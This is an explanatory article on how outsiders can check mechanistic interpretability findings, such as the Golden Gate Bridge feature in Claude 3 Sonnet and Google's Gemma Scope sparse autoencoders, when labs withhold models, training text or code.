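# Reproducing AI Interpretability Findings When Labs Keep Key Methods Private

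## What it takes to check an interpretability finding

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. The field exists because developers of modern AI systems design a training process that produces the capabilities, rather than writing the inner workings by hand. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases the developers do not understand the mechanisms that result.

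Many of the field's best-known findings come from companies such as Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A company typically publishes the finding, and sometimes a tool, but withholds the model, its training data or the reasons for its choices. Whether anyone else can confirm the finding then depends on exactly what it claims and what the company released.

The running example here is a claim from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) that a direction inside Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strongly amplified that direction, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Many claims in interpretability research are of this kind, that a certain direction in a certain model causes a certain behaviour.

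### Weights, activations and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token using its weights, the numbers set during training. A person with the weights can run the model and inspect each intermediate step. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, even if its training data are private. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the company's service, which returns text but does not give access to the weights or intermediate steps. Claude 3 Sonnet is a closed model, and Anthropic did not disclose even its size.

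The model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for that token, called its activations. A list of *n* numbers is also a point in a space of *n* dimensions, so researchers speak of directions. Templeton and colleagues worked on the activations halfway up the stack, in the residual stream, which is the running list that each layer reads from and adds to.

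Most of the numbers in the list have no single meaning, because a neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. Here, a feature is a tool's estimate of one such direction, with a label that researchers attach after reading the texts that activate it.

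Templeton and colleagues gave two kinds of evidence for labelling a feature "Golden Gate Bridge". The first was the text that activated it. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, graded roughly 1,000 text samples from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks. Because this shows a correlation, they tested for a cause with steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs and observing its behaviour. When they held the feature at ten times its maximum value, the model's answers changed accordingly.

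### The sparse autoencoder

The tool that found the bridge direction was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder takes the activations $x$ and computes how strongly each feature is present:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features end up switched off. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the features that remain:

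$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each column $d_i$ of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's direction. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many tokens:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty includes the length $\|d_i\|$ because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every direction to compensate.

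Two numbers describe the outcome. L0 is the mean number of features active on a token. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on a set of tools from Google, defines the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) as the mean reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation. The fraction of variance explained is 1 minus the FVU.

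A toy example shows how L0 and FVU are calculated. Suppose a model has two activations per token, and on four tokens they are (4, 0), (0, 4), (4, 4) and (0, 0). An SAE with one feature per axis subtracts 1 before applying the ReLU, so it returns (3, 0), (0, 3), (3, 3) and (0, 0). The numbers of active features are 1, 1, 2 and 0, so the L0, which is their average, is 1. The squared errors are 1, 1, 2 and 0, which total 4. The average activation is (2, 2), and each token is at a squared distance of 8 from it, for a total of 32. The FVU is therefore 4/32, or 0.125, and the SAE explains 87.5% of the variance.

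Subtracting 1 lowers the loss. With $\lambda = 2$, copying the activations exactly gives an average loss per token of 0 in error plus 2 × 4 in penalty, or 8. Subtracting 1 gives 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. Later designs avoid this shrinkage. The SAEs that McDougall and colleagues describe leave a feature's value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold, set it to zero otherwise, and penalise the number of active features instead of their size. On the toy data, such an SAE could reach an FVU of zero at the same L0. The reported figures therefore depend on how the SAE is designed and trained as well as on the model.

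Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. All three had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance (an FVU of at most 0.35).

A transcoder has the same two halves as an SAE but a different target. Each layer of a language model contains a sublayer, the MLP, that processes every token separately. A transcoder reads the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict its output $y$, again through a few active features, by minimising $\|y-\hat{y}\|^2$ under a sparsity constraint. A skip transcoder adds a term $W_{skip}\,x$ to the prediction, so that the features don't have to represent the linear part of the computation. When researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder features is linear, so they can trace how much one feature contributes to another. This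 is harder to do cleanly with SAEs.

L0 and explained variance don't measure whether the features are the ones the model uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on synthetic data with 3,200 known directions. The SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the directions. Automated scoring of labels has a similar weakness. When Korznikov and colleagues tested real models, SAEs with part of the dictionary frozen at or near its random starting values scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. An outsider who wants to check the bridge claim therefore needs enough access to the model to intervene on it.

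### Six things a full check needs

1. The model, in the exact version that the researchers studied. For the bridge claim this is version 3.0 of Claude 3 Sonnet, from 4 March 2024.
2. The text that the researchers fed to the model to collect activations. An SAE learns directions for what its text contains, and Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries.
3. The recipe for training the tool, which covers the dictionary size, the penalty, the learning rate, the number of steps and the scaling of the activations. These hang together. The Anthropic team used a penalty coefficient of 5 and warned that the number means something only given their way of scaling.
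4. The prompts and the grading rules. Here that includes the 0-to-3 scale and also the grader, Claude 3 Opus, which is itself a closed model.
5. The analysis code, which turns raw activations into reported figures and carries out the steering.
6. The design rationale, meaning the reasons for the method's choices, including the variants that the team tried and dropped.

The design rationale is the easiest of these to overlook, because an experiment can run without it. It matters when researchers have to work out why a repeat gave a different result. Templeton and colleagues explained some of their choices. They chose the middle layer because they expected abstract features there and because the residual stream took less compute to work on than the alternative, and they said they had little confidence that their training loss was the best guide to quality. The National Academies' *Reproducibility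 and Replicability in Science* (2019) reports that scientists make many decisions about data selection and parameter settings during a study, that these can affect the results, and that most scientists do not use the tools that would record them.

Small decisions in an interpretability experiment can have large effects on the result. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) gives the example of activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from a run on one prompt into a run on an altered version of it, to see which components restore the original answer. The way they alter the prompt can produce spurious results. The ranking of the components can also reverse depending on whether researchers score the answer by its probability or by the raw number from which the model computes that probability. The paper also recounts a dispute in which two peer-reviewed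 studies gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. Although neither team had hidden anything, it took a third study to establish that both were partly right and that the two studies were not comparable because of how each had run its experiments.

When some of the six are missing, readers have to take part of the finding on trust. *Position* (2026), a paper on verifying machine-learning research, treats any run that only the authors can perform as a weak point, and calls open code, data and trained models the most reliable basis for validation. Every run behind a claim about the inside of a closed model has this weakness. The paper accepts that privacy, licensing, commercial restrictions or security sometimes rule out open release, and proposes checking experiment logs and the computation of metrics as a fallback.

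### Reproduction, replication and stand-in models

The National Academies distinguish reproducibility (the same data and code give consistent results), replicability (studies of the same question, each with its own data, give consistent results) and generalizability (the result holds in other contexts or populations). These definitions need a slight adjustment for interpretability, because changing the model changes the object of study.

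Reproducing a finding means rerunning the original analysis on the same model with the same data and code. Someone with access to Claude 3 Sonnet and Anthropic's sparse autoencoder would load the Golden Gate Bridge feature, hold it at ten times its maximum activation, and compare the outputs with the published ones. This would catch a bug or a misreported number, but it wouldn't show whether the feature arose by chance in a single training run.

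A replication repeats the method on the same model with new data or a newly trained tool. For example, a researcher would train another SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, search its dictionary for a bridge direction and steer the model with it. This is a harder test, since Shi and colleagues report that dictionary size, training objective and random starting point all affect which features reappear.

Outsiders can do neither for Claude 3 Sonnet. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no closed model whose provider exposes its internal states, and they conclude that closed models are not sufficient for research on mechanisms. Open weights are enough for some questions, but a question about the effect of training data may require the data as well. Companies also retire models. Researchers had compared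 the behaviour of two versions of GPT-3.5 that have since been retired, so nobody can now repeat that work. Michaelov and colleagues allow an exception for existence proofs, since one demonstration that a closed system can do something establishes that it is possible. The bridge claim is partly of this kind, but users have to take Anthropic's word that a direction exists inside the model, whereas they can see for themselves when a closed model has solved a problem.

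Researchers can still repeat the study on a stand-in, an open model used in place of the closed one. Such a repeat is worth having, but although success would raise confidence in the original claim, failure would not lower it. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, call this kind of study a test of generalizability. They define a replication as a study for which any outcome would count as evidence about the earlier claim. By this standard, a repeat on a stand-in does not replicate a claim about Claude 3 Sonnet, however closely it follows the method.

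Otto Loewi showed with frog hearts that nerves act through a chemical, but later attempts to repeat the experiment failed, including his own. The original experiment had used winter frogs and the later ones summer frogs, whose hearts respond differently to the chemical. Until somebody worked that out, the failures looked like evidence against the claim. An interpretability finding may likewise fail to replicate in a second language model because the two models differ in architecture, starting weights or training data. If one of the models is closed, outsiders mostly do not know what the differences are.

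The Golden Gate Bridge finding involves a specific claim, that Claude 3 Sonnet has a direction that makes it talk as if it were the bridge, and a general claim, that large language models have steerable directions for things like famous landmarks. Reproducing the result on an open model supports the general claim and makes the specific one less surprising. Failing to reproduce it counts against the general claim, at least in its unrestricted form, but cannot refute the specific one, because Claude may have something the open model lacks. A failure should lower confidence in the specific claim only to the extent that this confidence rested on the general one. An attempt may also fail because the researchers had to guess at an undisclosed step and guessed wrong, which makes results on an open model harder to interpret even for the general claim.

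A successful repeat on a stand-in model supports the original finding only to the extent that there is reason to expect the two models to share the mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for judging this, and tests the simple case of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that attend to the immediately preceding token. Across nine random seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, these heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, but their position in the network varied much more. Researchers using a stand-in should therefore look for a feature that does the same job, without expecting it to be in the same place. However, Trott chose this mechanism partly for its simplicity, and all the Pythia models learned from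 the same data, so the result gives only modest support for extrapolating from a small open model to a commercial one with its own data and later training.

### Where labs publish

How a lab publishes a finding affects how many of the six things a reader gets. Anthropic puts much of its interpretability work on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, which labels some items as papers and others as notes. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which reports one of the field's best-known results, appeared there in May 2024 and reached a preprint server only two years later. For the fuller account of how they trained their SAEs, Templeton and colleagues refer readers to a post in the site's April 2024 update. At the start of that update, *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic asks readers to treat the contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting "rather than a mature paper".

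Other results come out in technical reports or system cards. Companies often publish technical reports alongside tools, as Google did with Gemma Scope 2. System cards accompany new models and describe how they were tested. Some results are peer reviewed for journals and conferences, which adds scrutiny but does not give reviewers access to a closed model.

Shi and colleagues note that several measurements in their review come from self-published reports on proprietary models, and that lack of access to those models limits how far others can repeat the measurements. They list four published measurements of what SAEs and transcoders leave unexplained, including the 65% figure for Claude 3 Sonnet. Three come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, and the fourth, the only one from a peer-reviewed paper, is for Gemma 2 9B, an open model.

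## Gemma Scope, released tools trained on unreleased text

Google's Gemma models are open, so outsiders can run checks on them that only Anthropic can run on Claude 3 Sonnet. But outsiders still need tools such as SAEs, which are expensive to train for every layer of a model. In August 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of trained SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the set covered every layer of the 2B and 9B models (the names give the approximate number of weights, in billions) and three layers of the 27B model. It contained more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in sparsity. Training them took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. The activations take up so much space because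 Gemma 2 9B produces 3,584 numbers per token at each point in its residual stream. At four bytes per number, 8 billion tokens fill about 100 tebibytes for one point in one layer.

Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has SAEs at three places in every layer (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream), a transcoder for every layer, and crosscoders, which are SAEs that work on four layers at once. The two smallest models also have the cross-layer transcoders used in circuit tracing. Dictionaries range from about 16,000 features to 1 million. McDougall and colleagues report that they stored about 110 petabytes of data and that the tools have over 1 trillion parameters in total. They believe it is the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. Anyone can load a tool with a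 few lines of code.

### Public, described and withheld

An outsider can get some, but not all, of the six things a full check needs. The table sorts Gemma Scope 2's ingredients by whether McDougall and colleagues released them or described them in their technical report.

| Ingredient | Status | What an outsider has |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 and the tools | Public | All the weights, and a file with each tool's exact L0 |
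| Optimiser settings | Described | Learning rate 7 × 10⁻⁵, batches of 4,096, warm-up schedules |
| Initialisation | Described | Random decoder directions of length 1, an encoder that starts as their transpose, thresholds of 0.001, biases of zero |
| Penalties | Partly described | The formulas, without the coefficients |
| Chat prompts | Public | Two open datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M |
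| Grading of feature labels | Partly described | An outline of the procedure, without the prompts or the name of the grading model |
| Training text | Withheld | Only that it has the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text |
| Text for most evaluations | Withheld | The same |
| Training code | No link in the report | Equations, and notes on one component |

The team trained the tools on the private text and also ran most of the evaluations on it. The first Gemma Scope also relied on private text for both, drawn from the distribution used for Gemma 1. For its chat evaluation, Lieberum and colleagues also took prompts from the private data used to fine-tune Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a closed Google model. The chat prompts for training Gemma Scope 2 are public, which is an improvement, but anyone who regenerates Gemma's responses to them has to guess the sampling settings.

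McDougall and colleagues also omit some smaller details: the number of training tokens, the weight of an extra penalty on features that fire too often, and which tools received a final round of tuning on the model's predictions. They refer readers to the first report for anything they left unchanged. The SAEs in that report were trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, depending on dictionary size, so a reader can make a reasonable guess at the token count.

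Some of these holes would close if the training code were available. The report credits Lieberum and a colleague with the original codebase but contains no link to it. Outsiders can train SAEs with independent open-source libraries, but they cannot check that Google's code does what the report describes. One detail shows why they might want to. To hold the number of active features $L_0$ near a target $T$, the team used the penalty

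$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{T}\,(L_0 - T)^2$$

The team explains the factor $2/T$ by saying that the penalty's gradient roughly matches that of the older penalty $\lambda L_0$ when $L_0$ is twice the target $T$. Differentiating the printed formula gives $4\lambda(L_0 - T)/T$, which equals $4\lambda$ at $L_0 = 2T$, four times the older gradient. The team may have used "roughly" loosely, or the formula may contain an error. They also do not state $\lambda$, so a reader cannot tell how strong the penalty was.

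McDougall and colleagues explain several of their choices, including some that failed. They first initialized the multi-layer tools by joining features from single-layer SAEs, but many of these features represented the same concept in different layers, so they began skipping features that closely resembled ones they had already picked. They also explain that they rescale activations so that one group of settings works across layers whose activations differ greatly in size. They give no reason for the learning rate, for lengthening the sparsity warm-up from 10,000 steps to 50,000, or for choosing the four depths at which they trained the widest range of tools. An appendix leaves some doubt about how they trained the multi-layer tools. They write there that the release contains only SAEs with learned thresholds, but also that they typically train multi-layer tools with a different method, BatchTopK,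 and convert them afterwards.

### An illustrative discrepancy

Suppose that an outsider runs one of the released SAEs on public text and measures an FVU of 0.20, where the report gives 0.15 on private text. (Both numbers are invented for this example.)

The gap may exist because the outsider measured differently. McDougall and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and left out special tokens, such as the marker for the start of a text. Sequence length matters because Lieberum and colleagues had found that reconstruction error rises steeply over the first few tokens of a sequence. They also found that running the model at lower numerical precision made a negligible difference. The outsider can test whether the settings explain the gap by repeating the measurement with the published ones.

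The public text may contain more material that the SAE handles badly. Lieberum and colleagues inserted their SAEs into the model and ran it on parts of the Pile, a public collection of text. The model's predictions worsened least on mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual dataset. They suspected that this was because the SAEs' training text was mostly English. An outsider could measure the FVU on each kind of text separately and might find a mixture that gives exactly 0.15, but that would not show that the private text resembles the mixture.

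A third possibility is that the SAE does equally well on both texts and the yardstick has moved, because the FVU divides the error by the variance of the activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few extremely large values put most of the variance along a single direction. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly. If it accounts for a share $w$ of the variance, then

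$$\mathrm{FVU} \approx (1 - w) \times \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

where $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$ is the fraction unexplained in all the other directions. Let $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$ be 0.30 on both texts. If $w$ is 1/2 on the private text, the FVU there is 0.15. If $w$ is 1/3 on the public text, the FVU there is 0.20. The outsider can measure $w$ on the public text but not on the private one.

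Training a new SAE on the public text would help a little. If its FVU on that text fell to 0.15, the public text would not be harder, and the released SAE's training text or recipe would be the more likely cause of the gap. If its FVU fell only to 0.20, either the text is harder or the outsider trained the SAE less well. No experiment on public text can show whether the reported 0.15 is a mistake or the private text really is easier. Google could settle the matter without releasing any training text by also reporting each tool's FVU on a fixed public sample.

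Outsiders can still use the released weights to learn things that the report omits. Delisle and Tan measured the released SAEs on held-out text and found that, in Gemma Scope 2, the median FVU outside the dominant direction was about 2.1 times the overall FVU. In the first Gemma Scope, the two were nearly equal. The content of the text mostly lies outside that direction, so Gemma Scope 2 users who care about content should expect about twice the error that the overall FVU indicates.

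### Matching features from two training runs

If Google published the text and the code, retraining a single SAE would take little compute. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 73,728 features on 500 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B in about 12 hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, 8 billion tokens would take about eight days. It is less clear that the new SAE would contain the same features.

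To find out, researchers compare the directions in the two dictionaries. The cosine similarity of two directions $d$ and $d'$ is

$$\cos(d, d') = \frac{d \cdot d'}{\|d\|\,\|d'\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers usually count 0.7 or more, an angle of up to about 46 degrees, as a match. Two random vectors would rarely reach 0.7, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they are almost always close to a right angle.

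The features have no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries requires a rule for matching them. The simplest rule matches each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but several features can have the same nearest neighbour. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Both A features have B1 as their nearest neighbour. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.8 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1.

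In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used this method to isolate the effect of the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger open model from Meta, the figure was 30%.

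The share of features unique to one run fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature matched to it in another run responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. Overlap between runs fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was also higher for the original ReLU design than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features per token. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations, rather than a list of the features the model uses.

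Retraining Gemma Scope would change more than the random seed. Lieberum and colleagues mention that their training jobs ran at different speeds, so they did not all see the same data in the same order.

### Unstable features in stable subspaces

When a feature fails to reappear, the second SAE may have missed something, or it may have represented the same thing with different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a small open model from OpenAI. Each SAE had 16,384 features and was trained on a billion tokens, and again only the seed differed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most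 5%.

The unstable features fired less often and tended to respond to surface patterns such as punctuation or parts of words. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

The unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered nearly the same region of activation space each time, and this region had fewer dimensions than the one covered by the stable features. Each run may therefore have described the same region with a different set of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, confining 20 of the features to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They caution that this explanation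 may not account for every unstable feature in a real model.

With more training, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Design mattered more than further training. SAEs with learned thresholds, the kind in Gemma Scope, had an unstable share of 3% to 5% and a stable share of 60% to 62%. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used larger dictionaries, other models and a stricter rule that also compared the encoders. Together, the two studies suggest that Gemma Scope 2's thresholds should make its features more stable, while its largest dictionaries should make them less stable.

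If an outsider retrains an SAE and cannot find one of Google's features, this shows only that the new dictionary divides the space differently. The original direction is still in the released weights, and anyone can steer Gemma with it. The instability of SAEs therefore does not undermine a claim that a certain direction steers the model, but a claim that the direction is one of the model's own units is much harder to defend if other runs do not find it.

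### Comparisons with random baselines

Unstable features are hard to detect from the usual quality scores. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B alongside three restricted versions. One had a decoder fixed at random directions, one had a fixed random encoder, and one had to keep its decoder directions at a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting values. This last version did almost as well as a fully trained SAE. Besides getting similar scores for labels, it scored 0.69 against the fully trained SAE's 0.72 at detecting concepts such as sentiment with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing facts.

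The versions with fully fixed parts explained clearly less of the variance (58% and 60%) than the partly fixed version (79%) or the trained SAE (85%), so the result does not show that random features are as good as learned ones. The partly fixed version still had plenty of room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is large in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, where a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with any given target.

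The experiment does show that SAEs can score well even when their feature directions depend mostly on the seed, which a comparison across seeds would reveal. If a feature in each of two partly fixed SAEs with different seeds learned exactly the same component, their random parts would still be nearly at right angles. The two features' similarity would be about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, far below the threshold of 0.7.

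Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in practice when they repeated their analysis on an untrained GPT-2. The labels could still score well, but the share of stable features fell sharply. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) had shown that SAEs can yield plausible labels even for a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing.

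### The extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2

Outsiders could not make such comparisons with the first Gemma Scope unless they trained SAEs themselves. The DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose in private correspondence that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed. This matters because another group had already published encouraging results on matching features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think those results probably depended on the shared seed. Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder directions stay near their starting values during training. This makes the explanation more plausible, because SAEs with the same starting point would then resemble each other regardless of what the model was doing.

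Gemma Scope 2 includes tools trained with additional seeds. McDougall and colleagues provide them for the SAEs and transcoders at the four selected depths and for the multi-layer tools, each for one combination of dictionary size and L0. Outsiders can now measure how many Gemma 3 features recur across seeds without training anything. They can also replicate a finding with little work. For example, someone who finds a feature for online scams in one SAE can look for its counterpart in the SAE trained with a different seed, steer the model with each, and compare the results.

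Researchers could also use the seeds to test whether the features that matter most to the model are reproducible. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In seven of the ten models they studied, the top 50 were less reproducible than the average feature, and in GPT-2 an average of 47 of the 50 failed to recur in another run. They traced this to the dominant direction, which different runs rebuild from different sets of features. Gemma 2 2B and 9B were exceptions, with 87% and 92% of the top 50 recurring. Outsiders can use the released files to check whether Gemma 3 behaves like Gemma 2.

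The extra seeds cover only one combination per group, so researchers cannot use them to measure how stability changes with dictionary size or sparsity. Researchers also cannot tell from these seeds what the private text contributed, because the report describes only one source of pretraining text.

### How features depend on the training text

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was very close to the reference at 25 million tokens, but the features needed much more data to stabilize. For one SAE design, the share of features that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. These figures may be too high, because in two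 of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs shared a starting point.

They also varied which activations the SAE was trained on while keeping the number fixed. Choosing activations as different from each other as possible, instead of at random, made reconstruction worse but raised label scores in 79% of comparisons. An outsider who matched Google's token count exactly could therefore still get a noticeably different SAE by selecting the data differently.

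The source of the text also seems to matter. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for GPT-2 on five datasets, using two seeds for each. One dataset was made for that model, and the others were public. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the *FaithfulSAE* team found that features agreed better across seeds when the training text came from the model itself, and argued that outside text can be partly unfamiliar to a model. This suggests a workaround for Gemma 3, in which outsiders generate text with the pretrained model and train SAEs on it. That text should be closer to the private distribution than an arbitrary public dataset would be, though outsiders couldn't measure how close.

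## Claude's dictionary features and their repeats on open models

Gemma Scope's users have the tools themselves, but outsiders have only Anthropic's written account of the Claude 3 Sonnet study's method and results. That account includes many examples besides the Golden Gate Bridge. In one, Templeton and colleagues set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum value and asked the model for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store. Its answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

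Five months later, Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models at once to find what further training had added to one of them. Again it published the method and the results but not the models or the dictionary. Outsiders repeated both studies on open models. Repeating the SAE study left most questions about Claude's own features unanswered, but in their work on crosscoders they found a flaw in the method.

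### A repeat on Llama 3.1

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested two general claims from the Claude study, that SAEs produce interpretable features and that these features can steer a model. They trained nothing themselves. They studied Llama 3.1 8B using SAEs from Llama Scope, a public collection with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers. They worked through Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up features and use them to steer a model. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the feature labels. To connect their results to Claude, they assumed a weak form of universality, the idea that models with similar tasks, data and architectures end up with similar features.

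As a counterpart to the bridge feature, they chose a layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It responded to coffee words in English, German and Japanese. They also wrote sentences for each grade on Anthropic's 0-to-3 scale, from quantum physics (0) to a creamy cappuccino (3), and the feature's activation rose with each grade. Llama normally completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but steering it by amplifying the feature changed the answer to coffee. When they suppressed the feature, Llama no longer named coffee as the part of a Swedish breakfast that comes mainly from Brazil.

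Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and had little effect in late layers. These results support the Anthropic team's choice of a middle layer. Three features with more abstract labels (sadness, hypothetical statements and list-making) also behaved as described. Ronge and colleagues concluded that the basic mechanics work as the Anthropic team claimed.

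### Misleading labels and erratic steering

Other features did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labeled "references to coffee", responded to the token "coff", so it also responded to "coffin". When the team suppressed it, Llama finished a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labeled "Morocco" responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". A feature labeled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences was just as active on the exposure of a photograph, and one labeled as climate change was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

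The labels were also a poor guide to the differences between features. Layer 18 alone has five features about coffee, whose labels emphasize drinks, cafés or cultural significance. For each label, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fitted it and measured how strongly all five features responded. The matching feature had the strongest response of the five for only two of the lists. The feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not respond to the word "coffee" on its own. It was active after "cup of" or "drank", including when the drink was poison.

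Steering could go wrong even when the feature's label looked right. Without steering, the model named baseball as its favourite sport. With a tennis feature at a coefficient of 1, it named soccer, and it named tennis only at 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee made the model mention coffee at a coefficient of 5, but at 6 the answer began with hot tea, and at 8 the grammar started to break down. A pigeon feature made the model name the American robin at every coefficient tested.

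Some of this may come from how the team measured steering. Templeton and colleagues expressed steering strength as a multiple of each feature's maximum activation. In the Llama study, according to its appendix, the coefficient multiplies the feature's direction directly, so a coefficient of 5 can be strong for a feature that normally has small activations and weak for one with large activations. Coffee features in deeper layers had larger activations, which might help explain why steering had so little effect there. (In the main text, the coefficient multiplies the feature's current activation, but that would do nothing to a feature that is switched off.) The team also sampled continuations with some randomness, using one fixed seed, so a slight change in the probabilities could have changed the answer from baseball to soccer even if the tennis feature had nothing to do with soccer. Measuring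 the probability of "tennis" at each strength would have been a better test.

### What the Llama results imply for Claude

Ronge and colleagues selected their examples by hand and acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so their paper gives no failure rate for Llama's features, let alone Claude's. They argue that a method for safety-critical use should not have failures this easy to find, and that Anthropic's presentation left the proportion of poor features unclear. Both points hold whatever the failure rate is in Claude.

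Llama Scope's dictionaries are about a thousand times smaller than Anthropic's largest, which could make Llama's features look either worse or better than Claude's. Shi and colleagues review evidence that a dictionary with too few features merges concepts that tend to occur together, which would make Llama's look worse. But they also describe an opposite problem, called absorption, in which a feature fails to activate on part of its own concept because a more specific feature activates instead. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, a feature for words beginning with S doesn't activate on "short", which has its own feature. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower for one active feature than for two. In tests on first-letter spelling, absorption became more common as dictionaries grew wider. Anthropic's SAEs had the same kind of penalty and far more features, so Claude's features could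 well have gaps of this kind.

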